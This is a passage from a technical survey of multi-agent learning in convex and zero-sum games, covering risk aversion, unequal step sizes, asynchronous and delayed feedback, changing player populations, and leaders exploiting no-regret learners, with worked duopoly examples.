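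where ξ_i is uniform between 0 and 1 and actions cannot be negative. For risk-neutral players the coefficient of x_1x_2 averages 5/3. The game is strongly monotone with constant 1/3 (the paper's formula would give 1), and the only equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.27). If both players use risk level 0.5, the coefficient becomes 2, and every point with x_1 + x_2 = 0.5 is an equilibrium.

When players are still more cautious, they can settle on different actions. At level 0.25, the coefficient is about 2.17 and the equilibria are (0.24, 0.24), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Gradient players who start with slightly different actions move away from (0.24, 0.24) and end at one of the other two, where one player does nothing.

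The same paper gives a condition that rules this out. Suppose each player's cost is the sum of a random part that depends only on the player's own action and a non-random part that makes the game strongly monotone with constant m. Then the risk-averse game is strongly monotone with constant m at every risk level, because the CVaR of the random part is convex in the player's own action and can only add curvature. The two-firm market meets this condition because the random per-unit cost ξ_i applies only to firm i's own output.

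### What seeing the others' actions is worth

The 2024 paper also covers risk-averse players who have enough information to estimate their gradients. Each player knows the formula for its own random cost, observes the draws of ξ_i and learns everyone's actions after each round. It can then recalculate what all its past draws would have cost at the current joint action, find the worst share and average the gradients over that share. By round t it has t draws to use, and no player has to hold an action fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that play converges to the risk-averse equilibrium with high probability if the game is strongly monotone.

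A player that does not know its cost formula also gains from seeing the other players' actions. Suppose firm 1 in the original two-firm market knows only that the price falls linearly with each firm's output. At outputs (0.6, 1.6), (0.6, 1.4) and (0.4, 1.6), its costs are −0.48, −0.60 and −0.40, so the prices are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. If it sees firm 2's outputs, it can work out from these three rounds that the price is 3 − x_1 − x_2, and from then on it can calculate its gradient exactly. If it doesn't see those outputs, it has only the noisy one-point estimates.

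In zero-sum games with sampled moves, seeing the opponent's moves restores the T^(−1/2) rate for the latest strategies. The earlier game with losing probabilities [2/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε; 1/3, 2/3] shows why. A row player who cannot see the moves of a column player at equilibrium learns nothing about ε. A row player who can see them can count its first-row losses separately for each column, and a few hundred rounds are enough to tell ε = 0.05 from ε = −0.05. Only the row player needs this information, because the column player's equilibrium strategy does not depend on ε.

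Observation does not remove the need to make bad moves. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with the game

[0, −1, 0; 1, 0, −ε; 0, ε, 0],

where the entries are the row player's losses. To find out how good it is for both players to choose their third move, they need to know ε, and they can learn it only when one of them plays its second move against the other's third. In that case the two players together could gain 1 + ε by switching. A player who simply mixes a little uniform exploration into its best strategy so far gets only T^(−1/4), even if it sees everything.

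Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the last. After each phase, both players estimate every entry of the matrix by averaging the outcomes they saw. They then solve the estimated game with a logarithmic barrier added, which keeps every move's probability above zero. The main step in the proof shows that no move's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one phase to the next, where d is the number of moves. A move played often in the new phase was therefore played often enough in the last one for the players to have usable estimates of its entries.

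After t rounds, the players' total possible gain from switching is at most of order d²/√t, up to logarithms. In tests on two security games, one of them 61 by 21, the algorithm beat five alternatives over ten million rounds. The bound is not very informative for a game of that size. With d = 61, it is still about 1.2 after ten million rounds, before constants, and the total gain can never exceed 2. Hait and colleagues suspect that the d² is not optimal.

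This method relies on the game being zero-sum. Once a player knows its own losses it also knows its opponent's, so each player can solve the whole game alone. In a general convex game, seeing the others' actions helps a player learn its own cost but not theirs. It can still gain its own gradient, but how much that lowers the convergence bound for mixed groups depends heavily on who else has one. With ten cost-only players and a million rounds, giving a gradient to the first player lowers the bound from 0.215 to 0.201, while giving one to the last, once the other nine have theirs, lowers it from 0.046 to 0.00001.

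## When players learn at different speeds or at different times

Players who see the same kind of feedback can still differ in how far they move after each round and how often they move. Suppose every player sees its exact gradient, so that only speed and timing can cause problems.

### Unequal step sizes

If each player i uses its own constant step η_i, the update becomes x_i(t + 1) = P_i(x_i(t) − η_i ∇_i C_i(x(t))). The equilibria do not change, because the gradient test applies to each player's gradient separately, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change which moves have a negative inner product with it.

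Unequal step sizes do change the route. If the two firms start at zero output and both use a step of 0.3, they climb together to (1, 1). If firm 2 uses 0.03 instead, firm 1 reaches 1.38 within five rounds, while firm 2 reaches only 0.26. Firm 1 then stays close to its best reply, slowly cutting its output as firm 2 expands.

Doubling a player's step size has the same effect as doubling its cost function instead. So players can learn at different speeds and still converge if the game's convergence condition holds after their costs are rescaled. Rosen's condition does, because it allows a different weight for each player. Strong monotonicity may not, but it implies Rosen's condition, so players in strongly monotone games also converge when they learn at different speeds.

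The proof for strongly monotone games measures the distance to equilibrium with each player's squared error divided by its own step:

V(x) = Σ_i ‖x_i − x*_i‖² / η_i.

Write z = x − x* and ΔF = F(x) − F(x*), with parts z_i and ΔF_i for player i. As in the equal-step proof, projection gives

‖x_i(t + 1) − x*_i‖² ≤ ‖z_i‖² − 2η_i⟨ΔF_i, z_i⟩ + η_i²‖ΔF_i‖².

Dividing by η_i removes the step from the middle term, so the middle terms add up to −2⟨ΔF, z⟩, which is at most −2m‖z‖². The last terms add up to at most η_max L²‖z‖². Since ‖z‖² is at least η_min V,

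V(x(t + 1)) ≤ (1 − η_min(2m − η_max L²)) V(x(t)).

The players converge geometrically whenever the longest step is below 2m/L², the same limit as before, but the shortest step limits how fast they converge. In the two-firm market, equal steps of 0.2 cut the error tenfold in about 10 rounds. If one firm uses a step of 0.02 instead, the same reduction takes about 78 rounds, because the fast firm can only adjust to the slow one.

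Chasnov and colleagues (2019) give a bound for unequal steps that does not get worse as the slowest player gets slower. If player i's step is m/(L²k_i), with every k_i at least 1, the number of rounds needed to cut the distance by a factor of R is at most 2(k_min L²/m²) ln R, where k_min is the smallest k_i. However, the theorem requires the game to remain strongly monotone, with a constant of at least m/k_min, after each player's cost is divided by k_i. This condition is demanding, and in the two-firm market only equal speeds satisfy it. It suits games in which the slow players have the most sharply curved costs, where short steps are appropriate anyway.

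### Two players cannot be destabilised by speed alone, but three can

Outside Rosen's class, whether players converge can depend on how fast each one learns. Near an interior equilibrium, players who take small steps approximately follow dz/dt = −ΓJz, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of their speeds. They converge if all eigenvalues of ΓJ have positive real parts.

Take two players who each choose a single number, and let J = [a, b; c, d]. For a two-by-two matrix, both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when the trace and the determinant are positive. With speeds η_1 and η_2 these are

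η_1 a + η_2 d and η_1η_2(ad − bc).

In a convex game a and d are never negative, so the trace is positive if either of them is. The sign of the determinant does not depend on the speeds. An equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of speeds is therefore stable at every ratio, as Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*. They also found that gradient play in non-convex games of this kind can settle at points that are not equilibria, but that each such point becomes unstable at some ratio of speeds.

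The result fails when a player's action has several components. Suppose player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses (y_1, y_2), and their costs are

½x² + 7xy_1 + xy_2 and 2y_1² + ½y_2² + xy_1 − xy_2.

At equal speeds the players converge to (0, 0, 0). If player 1 moves four times as fast as player 2, they spiral away.

A companion paper with the same main title, by Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), proves that speed cannot destabilise an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if each player's cost is strictly curved in its own action there. For potential games it gives only a sufficient condition, which as printed uses the players' largest curvatures, although the proof needs the smallest. In fact, speed makes no difference to the stability of an equilibrium in a potential game, because J is symmetric and multiplying a symmetric matrix by positive speeds never changes how many of its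 eigenvalues are positive.

With three players, single-number actions are enough to cause trouble. Three equally fast players with the matrix from the earlier table,

J = [0.1, −2, 1; −2, 0.2, 4; −3, −4, 1.7],

converge. If player 1 is twice as fast, the eigenvalues of ΓJ are about 3.09 and −0.49 ± 4.19i. The players now spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium roughly doubles with each turn. Shorter steps do not help, since they only slow the spiral down.

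The equilibrium becomes unstable if player 1 learns only about 13% faster than the others, or if player 3 slows by about 11%. Player 2 can learn at any speed without destabilising it. So a player can cause divergence by taking shorter steps, whereas a single learner would expect shorter steps to help prevent it.

Differences in speed can also appear to help when most of the gain comes from one player's longer step. The vector-action paper simulates a zero-sum game in which the players mostly circle. With player 1's step fixed at 0.001, convergence is fastest when player 2's step is about 28 times as long. The error then shrinks by about 0.6% per round, compared with 0.03% when both use 0.001. If both used 0.028, the error would shrink by about 0.8% per round.

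### Whether it pays to be slow

Chasnov and colleagues also suggest that a player who learns slowly has an advantage over one who learns quickly. They observe that the fast player moves to the minimum of its own cost and waits there while the slow player changes its action, and they compare the slow player to a leader and the fast one to a follower. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, the published version by Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, repeats the suggestion.

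Part of this has been proved. Suppose two players see noisy gradients and use shrinking steps, and player 2's step shrinks faster, for example 1/(1 + k ln(k + 1)) in round k against 1/(1 + k) for player 1. If play stays bounded and player 1's cost is convex in its own action, then player 1's action converges to its best reply to player 2's current action. Player 2 in effect follows its own gradient along the line of player 1's best replies.

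A slow player of this kind is not a true leader, because it does not anticipate how its rival will react. When firm 2 is slow in the two-firm market, firm 1 produces (3 − x_2)/2. Firm 2's gradient is then 1.5x_2 − 1.5, so it settles at the equilibrium output of 1. If it anticipated firm 1's reaction, it would choose 1.5.

Any advantage therefore has to come from payoffs earned on the way to equilibrium or, in games with several equilibria, from which one the players reach. Before equilibrium, a slow firm stays near its starting output for longer. When the firms start at (0, 0) with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.03, the fast firm earns 1.87 per round after five rounds and the slow firm earns 0.36. When they start at (1.5, 1.5), the fast firm cuts its output first, and after five rounds it earns 0.67 while the slow firm earns 1.13. Learning slowly helps a firm that starts with a large output and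 hurts one that starts with a small output.

Chasnov and colleagues study a nonconvex game in which two players choose angles θ_1 and θ_2 on a circle, and each wants to be near its own target but far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria, (−1.063, 1.014) and (1.408, −0.325). They ran it with step sizes of 0.171 and 0.017 and found that changing the players' relative speeds changes which equilibrium they reach from some starting points.

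The example does not support the claim that the slow player gains. The players' costs are about −0.97 and −1.70 at the first equilibrium and −0.32 and −1.29 at the second, so both prefer the first. Players who start at (π/3, π/3) with equal steps reach the first equilibrium. If player 2 is ten times as fast, player 2 moves to about −0.3 before player 1 has moved far, and they end at the second equilibrium. Player 1, the slow player, then has a cost of −0.32 instead of −0.97.

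Chasnov and colleagues give another example in which four particles have to cross a circle without colliding, and the choice of slow learner again determines which equilibrium the particles reach. They suggest that an agent might learn slowly to stay close to its original plan. That seems a better reason to learn slowly than expecting a general advantage from it.

### Updating at different times

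Some firms review their output daily and others once a season. Wang and colleagues model this in their 2025 paper on asynchronous games, which introduced their general form of quasidominance. Everyone plays in every round, but each player updates its action only on its own schedule and otherwise repeats it. A player that updates uses its current gradient. The only restriction is that every player updates at least once in any B consecutive rounds.

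When steps are small, updating more often has much the same effect as learning faster. Over a block of B rounds, the joint action changes by approximately −ηAJz, where A is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the number of updates each player makes. In their first simulation, Wang and colleagues use the fragile three-player matrix, with player 1 updating every round and the other two every second round. Play diverges however small the step is, although it converges when everyone updates every round.

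In the second simulation, the three players' own curvatures are 1, 1 and 2. These exceed the total sizes of the other players' effects on their gradients, which are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.7, so the game is quasidominant with r = (1, 1, 1). The players converge when they update every 7, 5 and 3 rounds, and do so more slowly when they update every 17, 13 and 7. Cost-only players converge much more slowly than gradient players. Wang and colleagues present both simulations as markets, but each has a firm whose equilibrium output is negative (about −0.68 and −2.1), so they are better read as tests of linear systems.

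Quasidominance works because it limits each player's error separately. Suppose each action is a single number and J is constant, and let

V = max_i |z_i| / r_i.

If player i updates with a step of at most 1/J_ii, its new error is at most

(1 − ηJ_ii)|z_i| + η Σ_{j≠i} |J_ij||z_j| ≤ r_i V (1 − ηε),

where ε is the smallest value over the players of J_ii − Σ_{j≠i} r_j|J_ij|/r_i. Quasidominance says exactly that some r makes ε positive. An update thus brings the player's own weighted error below V and leaves everyone else's error unchanged. The order of the updates is irrelevant, and after B rounds every player has updated at least once, so V has shrunk by a factor of at least 1 − ηε. The argument also works if a player reacts to old values of the other players' actions, as long as they are not too old.

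Wang and colleagues prove slower rates for general convex costs. With exact gradients, their bound on the squared distance to equilibrium after T rounds is of order

B³ ln(T/B) / T.

In the proof, the squared error contracts only once per block, so T rounds give T/B contractions. Each block also adds an error of order η²B², because a player may move up to B times within the block while the analysis compares it with its position at the start. The step size η = B ln(T/B)/(εT) balances the contraction against this error, but to set it the players must know T, B and ε, and ε depends on everyone's costs.

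The published bound is loose. The argument with V extends to smooth, strongly convex costs, which the published analysis also assumes, and gives geometric convergence at a constant step size. In the second simulation, ε = 0.3. With a step size of 0.5 and B = 7, each block multiplies V by at most 0.85, so the largest error falls by a factor of about ten billion in 1,000 rounds. The published bound for the same case is about 1.7, before including constants.

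With cost-only feedback, a player experiments only in the rounds before its updates and repeats its last perturbed action in between. Its rivals' perturbations may therefore date from different earlier rounds, and the players' estimates no longer match the gradients of one common smoothed game. Each estimate is still correct on average for the player's own smoothed cost, given what the others are playing. With experiments of size B/T^(1/3), the bound on the expected squared distance is of order

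B² ln(T/B) / T^(1/3).

Apart from the logarithm, this bound depends on T in the same way as the one Bravo and colleagues proved in 2018 for players who all update in every round. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a rate of T^(−1/2) is possible here.

### Is strong monotonicity enough?

Wang and colleagues state that strong monotonicity does not guarantee convergence in asynchronous games. They also state that quasidominance is a tight condition, because play may diverge without it. Their examples do not establish either claim.

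The three-player matrix does not satisfy even Rosen's condition, which is weaker than strong monotonicity. Their other example is J = [1, −1; −1, 1], for which they say that play never converges to the origin. This is true, but every point with x_1 = x_2 is an equilibrium of this game, and with small steps the players converge to one of them.

Fixed update periods cannot produce a counterexample if the steps are small. Suppose three players in a strongly monotone game update every 1, 2 and 2 rounds, or every 7, 5 and 3. The pattern of updates repeats, so A is the same in every repetition, and the players behave like players who learn at constant but unequal speeds. The proof with V = Σ_i ‖x_i − x*_i‖²/η_i covers that case.

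A timetable that changes in step with the players' rotation can do harm. Take

J = [0.1, 1; −1, 0.1],

which is strongly monotone with m = 0.1. Divide time into blocks of two rounds. In each block one player updates twice and the other once, so B = 2. If the same player always has the extra update, the players circle the equilibrium and their distance from it roughly halves with each turn.

The extra update could instead switch between the players every quarter turn. Starting from (0, 1), player 1 has the extra update, and player 1's action reaches −1.19 by the time player 2's action reaches 0. Player 2 then has the extra update, and player 2's action reaches −1.42 by the time player 1's action returns to 0. Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by about 1.19, so a full turn doubles it.

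| Quarter turns completed | Player with the extra update in the last one | Joint action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | (0, 1) |
| 1 | player 1 | (−1.19, 0) |
| 2 | player 2 | (0, −1.42) |
| 3 | player 1 | (1.70, 0) |
| 4 | player 2 | (0, 2.02) |

These figures are for very small steps. With a step of 0.01, a quarter turn takes about 227 rounds. Taking shorter steps does not solve the problem, since a timetable that switches less often does the same damage. Strong monotonicity is therefore not enough to guarantee convergence for every timetable with a given B, and Wang and colleagues' claim is correct. The calculation also exposes a gap in their argument for linear games, which checks that −AJ is stable for each A separately. Here it is stable for both values of A, and switching between them still causes divergence. (Their theorem for quasidominant games does not rely on this step.)

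A timetable is unlikely to follow the rotation this closely by accident, and divergence also requires weak damping. With 0.25 instead of 0.1 on the diagonal, each quarter turn multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 0.91, and the players converge despite the switching.

Quasidominance is not necessary either. In a potential game, a small gradient step by one player, or by several at once, lowers the potential. If the game is also strongly monotone, the players converge under every timetable with a finite B. The three-firm linear market is such a game, and it is not quasidominant.

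For games with quadratic costs and sufficiently small steps, the conditions compare as follows.

| Condition on the game | Constant unequal speeds | Every timetable with an update each B rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential and strongly monotone | converges | converges |
| Quasidominant | converges | converges |
| Strongly monotone | converges | can diverge |
| Rosen's condition | converges | can diverge |
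| Only the eigenvalues of J have positive real parts | can diverge | can diverge |

### Feedback that arrives late

Delayed feedback differs from asynchrony in that players can move in every round but have to rely on gradients from earlier rounds. In an asynchronous game, a player may wait a long time before moving, but it uses a fresh gradient when it does.

Even one round of delay can stop players from converging. If the two firms start at zero output and use a step of 1/3, their first gradients are −3 and they move to the equilibrium (1, 1) in one round. If each gradient arrives a round late, each firm's output cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever. The firms raise output past 1 because they are responding to the previous round's higher price.

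A shorter step fixes this, and the step must shrink more in games where the players circle. For J = [0.1, 1; −1, 0.1], the longest safe step is about 0.2 without delay and about 0.2/(2d + 1) when all feedback is d rounds late. With a step of 0.01, the players can tolerate delays of up to nine rounds.

Optimistic rules suffer more because they depend on predicting the next gradient. Let n be the weight a player gives to the latest change it has seen, so that it acts on its newest gradient plus n times that change. The standard rule has n = 1. In the circling game with costs xy and −xy, a step of η and a delay of m rounds, a short calculation shows that each round shrinks the distance by a fraction of about

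η²(n − m − ½).

The standard rule brings the players to equilibrium when there is no delay, but a delay of one round makes it drive them away. With a step size of 0.1, after 1,000 rounds they are about 200 times as far from equilibrium as when they started, which is worse than plain gradient play without delay. With n = 2, their distance from equilibrium instead shrinks to no more than 0.6% of its starting value.

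*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) develops this remedy and proves that play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum polymatrix games when the weight is larger than the delay. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026) proves geometric convergence for two players in unconstrained games with costs x·By and −x·By, where B is an invertible matrix. Both assume a fixed delay, which a player must know to choose the weight.

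Another remedy for a fixed delay of d rounds is to run d + 1 copies of a learning rule in turn, so that each copy receives its feedback before it acts again. When both players of a zero-sum game do this, their regrets stay of order d + 1, up to logarithms, and no rule can improve on that order in general. But the players must agree on the schedule.

*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the delays. It studies two-player zero-sum games with smooth costs, where the delays can vary unpredictably from round to round. Let σ be the largest number of past rounds whose feedback is missing at any one time, and let D be the sum of all the delays. If both players use the paper's method, each has regret of order σ + 1 regardless of the number of rounds T, so their average actions approach equilibrium at a rate of (σ + 1)/T.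 Against an arbitrary opponent, a player's regret is of order √(T + D). Both orders of regret are optimal.

For example, if all feedback arrives ten rounds late over 10,000 rounds, then σ = 10 and √(T + D) is about 330, compared with 100 without delay.

Delay makes prediction errors harder to offset. Without delay, a prediction is wrong by at most a constant times the players' movement since the previous round. Optimistic rules also penalise a player for moving away from its previous action, and this penalty offsets the error. With delay, the gradient that just arrived may date from an action many rounds ago, and the penalty no longer offsets the movement since then. Esposito and colleagues therefore penalise distance from several past actions, including those whose gradients have just arrived. They also limit the total weight each action can receive over time, since an action may serve as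 a reference in several rounds and the penalties would otherwise add up. Each player uses as its prediction the oldest gradient it has received but not yet used that way.

The fast rate relies on both players having the same delays, so that their predictions come from the same past round. The paper also extends the method to delays that differ between players and to games with more than two players. In all cases, the players must know bounds on their gradients and on how fast the gradients change.

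### Late costs

Delays combined with cost-only feedback are common in online advertising. A click is visible within seconds, but a sale may follow days later. Héliou, Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2020), in *Gradient-free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards*, cite a study of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which more than 10% of sales came over two weeks after the click. In their example game, advertisers bid for a website's traffic, and each receives a share proportional to its bid.

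In their method, GOLD, a player perturbs its action and forms the same one-point gradient estimate as before, but the cost may arrive late. The player multiplies the cost by the random direction it used in the original round, so it has to remember those directions. Costs may also arrive out of order and in bunches, so the player queues them and uses at most one per round, oldest first. Using a whole bunch at once would add up many noisy, outdated estimates and move the player too far.

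If the cost of round t arrives fewer than about t^α rounds later, with α below 1, a player's regret is of order

T^(3/4) + T^(2/3 + α/3).

The first term is the usual regret of a one-point method, so delays that grow more slowly than t^(1/4) do not worsen the bound. With α = ½, the bound is T^(5/6). Héliou and colleagues also prove that if all players use GOLD in a game satisfying Rosen's condition, their actions converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1, even though delays can grow without limit and differ between players. They give no convergence rate.

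*On the Convergence Rates of A Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm* (2022) applies the same kind of queue to potential games with gradient feedback. Each player's delay can grow as a power of the round number. A player whose queue is empty keeps its action until feedback arrives, so irregular delays also make the players update at different times.

### Players who come and go

The set of players can also change from round to round. Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024), in *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations*, study a fixed pool of N players, where player i takes part in each round with probability p_i, independently of the past. The links between players are also random. Each player's cost depends on its own action and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions, divided by N. Players who are present take a projected gradient step on their cost in that round,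 and absent players keep their actions unchanged.

Al Taha and colleagues show that this is noisy gradient play in a fixed game, in which each player's cost is its expected cost over who takes part and which links form. A player's chance of taking part acts as its step size, so if player i takes part half as often as player j, it moves on average half as fast. These differences don't prevent convergence if the expected game is strongly monotone, for the same reason that constant unequal steps don't. This holds even if the games played on particular days are not strongly monotone.

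If the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, the actions converge with probability 1 to the equilibrium of the expected game. Players who rarely take part make the noise worse, since the bound on its size contains the term 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of taking part among the players.

The equilibrium of the expected game is a compromise between the games the players actually face. Suppose each firm in the two-firm market is present half the time. A firm that is present expects its rival to sell half its usual output on average, so its gradient is 2x_1 + ½x_2 − 3, and both firms settle at 1.2 units. When both are present, a firm could raise its profit from 0.72 to 0.81 by producing 0.9 instead, if its rival stays at 1.2. When it is alone, it could raise its profit from 2.16 to 2.25 by producing 1.5.

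In a large network these gaps shrink, because random absences largely cancel out in an average over many neighbours. Al Taha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned actions are close to an equilibrium of the game played on any given day, and they use this to bound the players' regret.

### Firms that do not know they have rivals

The most extreme lack of coordination is that players do not know they are in a game. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study this case in markets with sticky prices. The price in the next period is

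s × (today's price) + (1 − s)(a − b × total output) + noise,

where s measures how sticky the price is. A firm's output therefore affects its future profits as well as its current ones, which makes this a richer setting than the repeated convex games so far. Each firm sees only the price and its own output. It believes that it is alone and that anything it cannot explain is noise.

For a stretch of time, each firm follows a rule that makes its output a linear function of the price, with small random variations, and collects data. It then fits a linear model of the price and computes the best rule for that model. It repeats this process with longer stretches and smaller variations. The firms can update at different times, and their schedules can be random.

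The fitted model gets the price's stickiness wrong, but the error is useful because it accounts for the rival's behaviour, even though the firm doesn't know this. Suppose s = 0.5, b = 1, and the only rival always sells 0.4 units for each unit of price. The rival's sales lower next period's price by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for each unit of today's price, so the firm estimates a stickiness of 0.3 instead of 0.5. It estimates its own effect on the price correctly because its random variations are independent of the rival's. The firm's best rule for the fitted model is therefore approximately a best reply to the rival's current rule.

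Play then resembles repeated best replies, with errors that shrink as the firms gather data. Chu and colleagues prove that if each round of such replies multiplies the rules' distance from equilibrium by a factor ζ below 1, the rules converge with probability 1 to the complete-information equilibrium. If each stretch between updates is λ times as long as the last, the firms make about ln t / ln λ updates by time t, so best replies alone leave an error of order t^(ln ζ / ln λ). Limited data leave an error of about t^(−1/4), and the total error shrinks at the slower of the two rates. When the stretches double in length, the data set the slower rate if ζ is below about 0.84.

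In simulated markets with two firms, profits were lower during learning than at equilibrium, whether or not prices were sticky. Total surplus (the combined gains of buyers and sellers) fell persistently only when prices were very sticky, which is also when market concentration rose most. Publishing the total output made learning much faster and reduced these losses. The method also worked when demand was slightly curved, and the firms learned a close linear approximation of the equilibrium rules.

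Convergence depends on the stability condition. When the equilibrium was not globally stable, the simulated firms could keep oscillating. More data does not stop the oscillation, because each firm responds correctly to rules that its rivals are about to change.

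## When players use different rules or exploit one another's

The convergence theorems describe where play goes when every player follows an assigned rule. A self-interested player would keep to its rule only if it could not lower its own cost by deviating. In the two-firm market, a firm can lower its cost by deviating, provided that its rival keeps learning.

### Committing against a learner

Suppose both firms are at the equilibrium, (1, 1). Firm 2 follows its gradient with a step of 1/3, while firm 1 stops learning and produces 1.5 in every round. Firm 2's output falls from 1 to 0.83, then 0.78, and approaches 0.75, its best reply to 1.5. Firm 1 earns 0.75 in the first round, but its profit then rises to 1, 1.08 and 1.11, approaching 1.125. By the fifth round it has earned more in total than it would have at the equilibrium. Firm 2's profit, which was 1 at the equilibrium, approaches 0.5625.

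Firm 1 chooses 1.5 because firm 2 ends up at (3 − x_1)/2 for any x_1 that firm 1 commits to. Firm 1 therefore earns x_1(3 − x_1)/2 in the long run, which is largest at x_1 = 1.5. A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing first and letting the other player reply.

Firm 2's regret in each round is (x_2 − 0.75)², which adds up to only about 0.07 over all rounds. Firm 1's regret grows by 0.14 per round, because it would earn more by producing 1.125 if firm 2 stayed at 0.75. But regret is calculated as if the rival would not react. If firm 1 cut its output to 1.125, firm 2 would expand to about 0.94 and firm 1's profit would fall to 1.05. Firm 1 therefore gains despite its regret. Because that regret keeps growing, the theorem that the average play of no-regret players in this market converges to the Nash equilibrium does not apply here.

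Commitment works only against a rival who learns. If both firms commit to 1.5, the price is zero and neither earns anything. If its rival has already committed, a firm does best to keep learning.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove the general result for finite two-player games. If the learner has no regret and no weakly dominated moves, a leader who commits to a strategy can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value. The best commitment often leaves the learner indifferent between several replies, so in the proof the leader changes its mixture slightly to make the reply it wants strictly best. The learner would then have regret if it played anything else in more than a vanishing share of rounds. In the quantity market, the learner's cost is strictly convex in its own output, so it has only one best reply and the leader can skip this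 step.

With two or more learners, the leader may not get its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a finite game with two learners in which the leader earns less, because no-regret learners need not reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the learners reply with a correlated equilibrium. This problem does not arise in linear quantity competition. If a third firm joins the market and firm 1 commits to 1.5, the other two average 0.5 each whatever no-regret rules they use, because their game is socially concave. Firm 1's profit is linear in their outputs, so it earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5625 at the three-firm equilibrium. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) studies how a leader can compute its commitment from gradients in games with continuous actions, when the followers'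 game is strongly monotone.

### Changing the commitment over time

Firm 1 can earn more than 1.125 if firm 2's rule weights old and new rounds equally. The step size 1/(2t), which keeps firm 2's regret at order log T, does this. With this step size, firm 2's output is always the best reply to firm 1's average output so far.

Suppose firm 1 produces 2 in the first half of a long game and 1.25 in the second. In the first half, firm 2 produces 0.5 and firm 1 earns 1 per round, the same as at the equilibrium. In the second half, firm 2's best reply would be 0.875, but it responds to firm 1's average output, which still includes the first half, so its own output rises only to 0.69. Firm 1 now earns about 1.42 per round, which brings its average over the whole game to 1.21. Firm 2 averages 0.47 per round over the game. Firm 2's regret per round still tends to zero, since no fixed output would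 have earned it more than 0.47 against this rival.

Deng and colleagues discovered this kind of exploitation in finite games. They call a rule mean-based if it rarely plays a move whose total payoff so far is clearly below another move's. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards the moves with the highest total payoffs so far. In some games where the learner has three moves, a leader can earn strictly more than its Stackelberg value in every round against any such rule. The learner's next move depends only on the running totals of its payoffs, so the leader faces a control problem in which it steers those totals.

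A stronger guarantee, low *swap regret*, prevents this. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned under any rule of the form "whenever you played a, play b instead". Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Across the rounds in which the learner makes a given move, that move must be nearly a best reply to the leader's average play, so the leader cannot earn more in those rounds than it could by committing to that average. Firm 2 violates this condition in the second half of the example, because it would have earned more by producing 0.875 whenever it produced about 0.6. When the learner has only two moves, low ordinary regret already implies low swap regret, so this exploitation requires at least three moves.

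*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) has the closest general result for continuous actions. It covers games where each player's action set is a convex polytope and payoffs are linear in each player's action. In these games, a new version of swap regret is low exactly when the learner is safe from manipulation over time, and efficient learning rules can keep it low. The quantity market is not covered because a firm's cost is quadratic in its own output.

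In that market, firm 2 could protect itself with a short memory. If it uses a constant step of at most 1/2, firm 1 cannot raise its long-run average profit above 1.125 by varying its output. Through the price, varying output lowers firm 1's average profit by the variance of that output, and firm 2's delayed reactions return at most half of the loss. But constant steps can leave firm 2 with regret that grows in proportion to T, for example against a rival whose output alternates between two levels.

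A learner may not want complete protection from manipulation. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some finite games both players do better when the learner can be manipulated.

### What the leader has to know

Firm 1 can calculate its best commitment because it knows how firm 2 will reply. If it didn't know, it would have to experiment. Testing an output takes only a few rounds against a learner with constant steps. Against a learner who replies to the average of all past play, each test must last about as long as the whole game so far, so the total number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of tests. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds the same contrast in finite games. In one game with M moves, a leader can learn its best commitment in a number of rounds polynomial in M against any learner with low swap regret, but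 needs exponentially many against mean-based learners.

Even a leader who knows everyone's payoffs may struggle to plan a commitment that changes over time. The Stackelberg value of a finite two-player game is easy to compute by solving one linear programme for each possible reply. However, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best sequence of play against a given learner can be computationally hard.

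Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that, in finite games, protecting learners from exploitation is harder when there are several of them. Their motivating example is a marketplace owner who faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the owner can gain by changing its play over time. The sellers randomise independently in each round, but their moves can become correlated across rounds, as when two sellers both alternate between the same two prices.

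Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the sellers jointly and give each one low swap regret. The sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that this burden is unavoidable, because efficient rules with the same guarantees would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The sellers must also know one another's payoffs, so these rules are not uncoupled.

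### What a regret bound is worth

Researchers often summarise a rule by its regret when everyone uses it and its regret when someone does not. Yu and Zhao (2026) call these cases honest and dishonest play in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, which studies two-player zero-sum games on convex sets with exact gradients.

| Game | Honest play: sum of both regrets | Dishonest play: own regret |
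| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost linear in each player's action | constant | order √T |
| Cost with curvature λ in each player's action | constant | order (log T)/λ |

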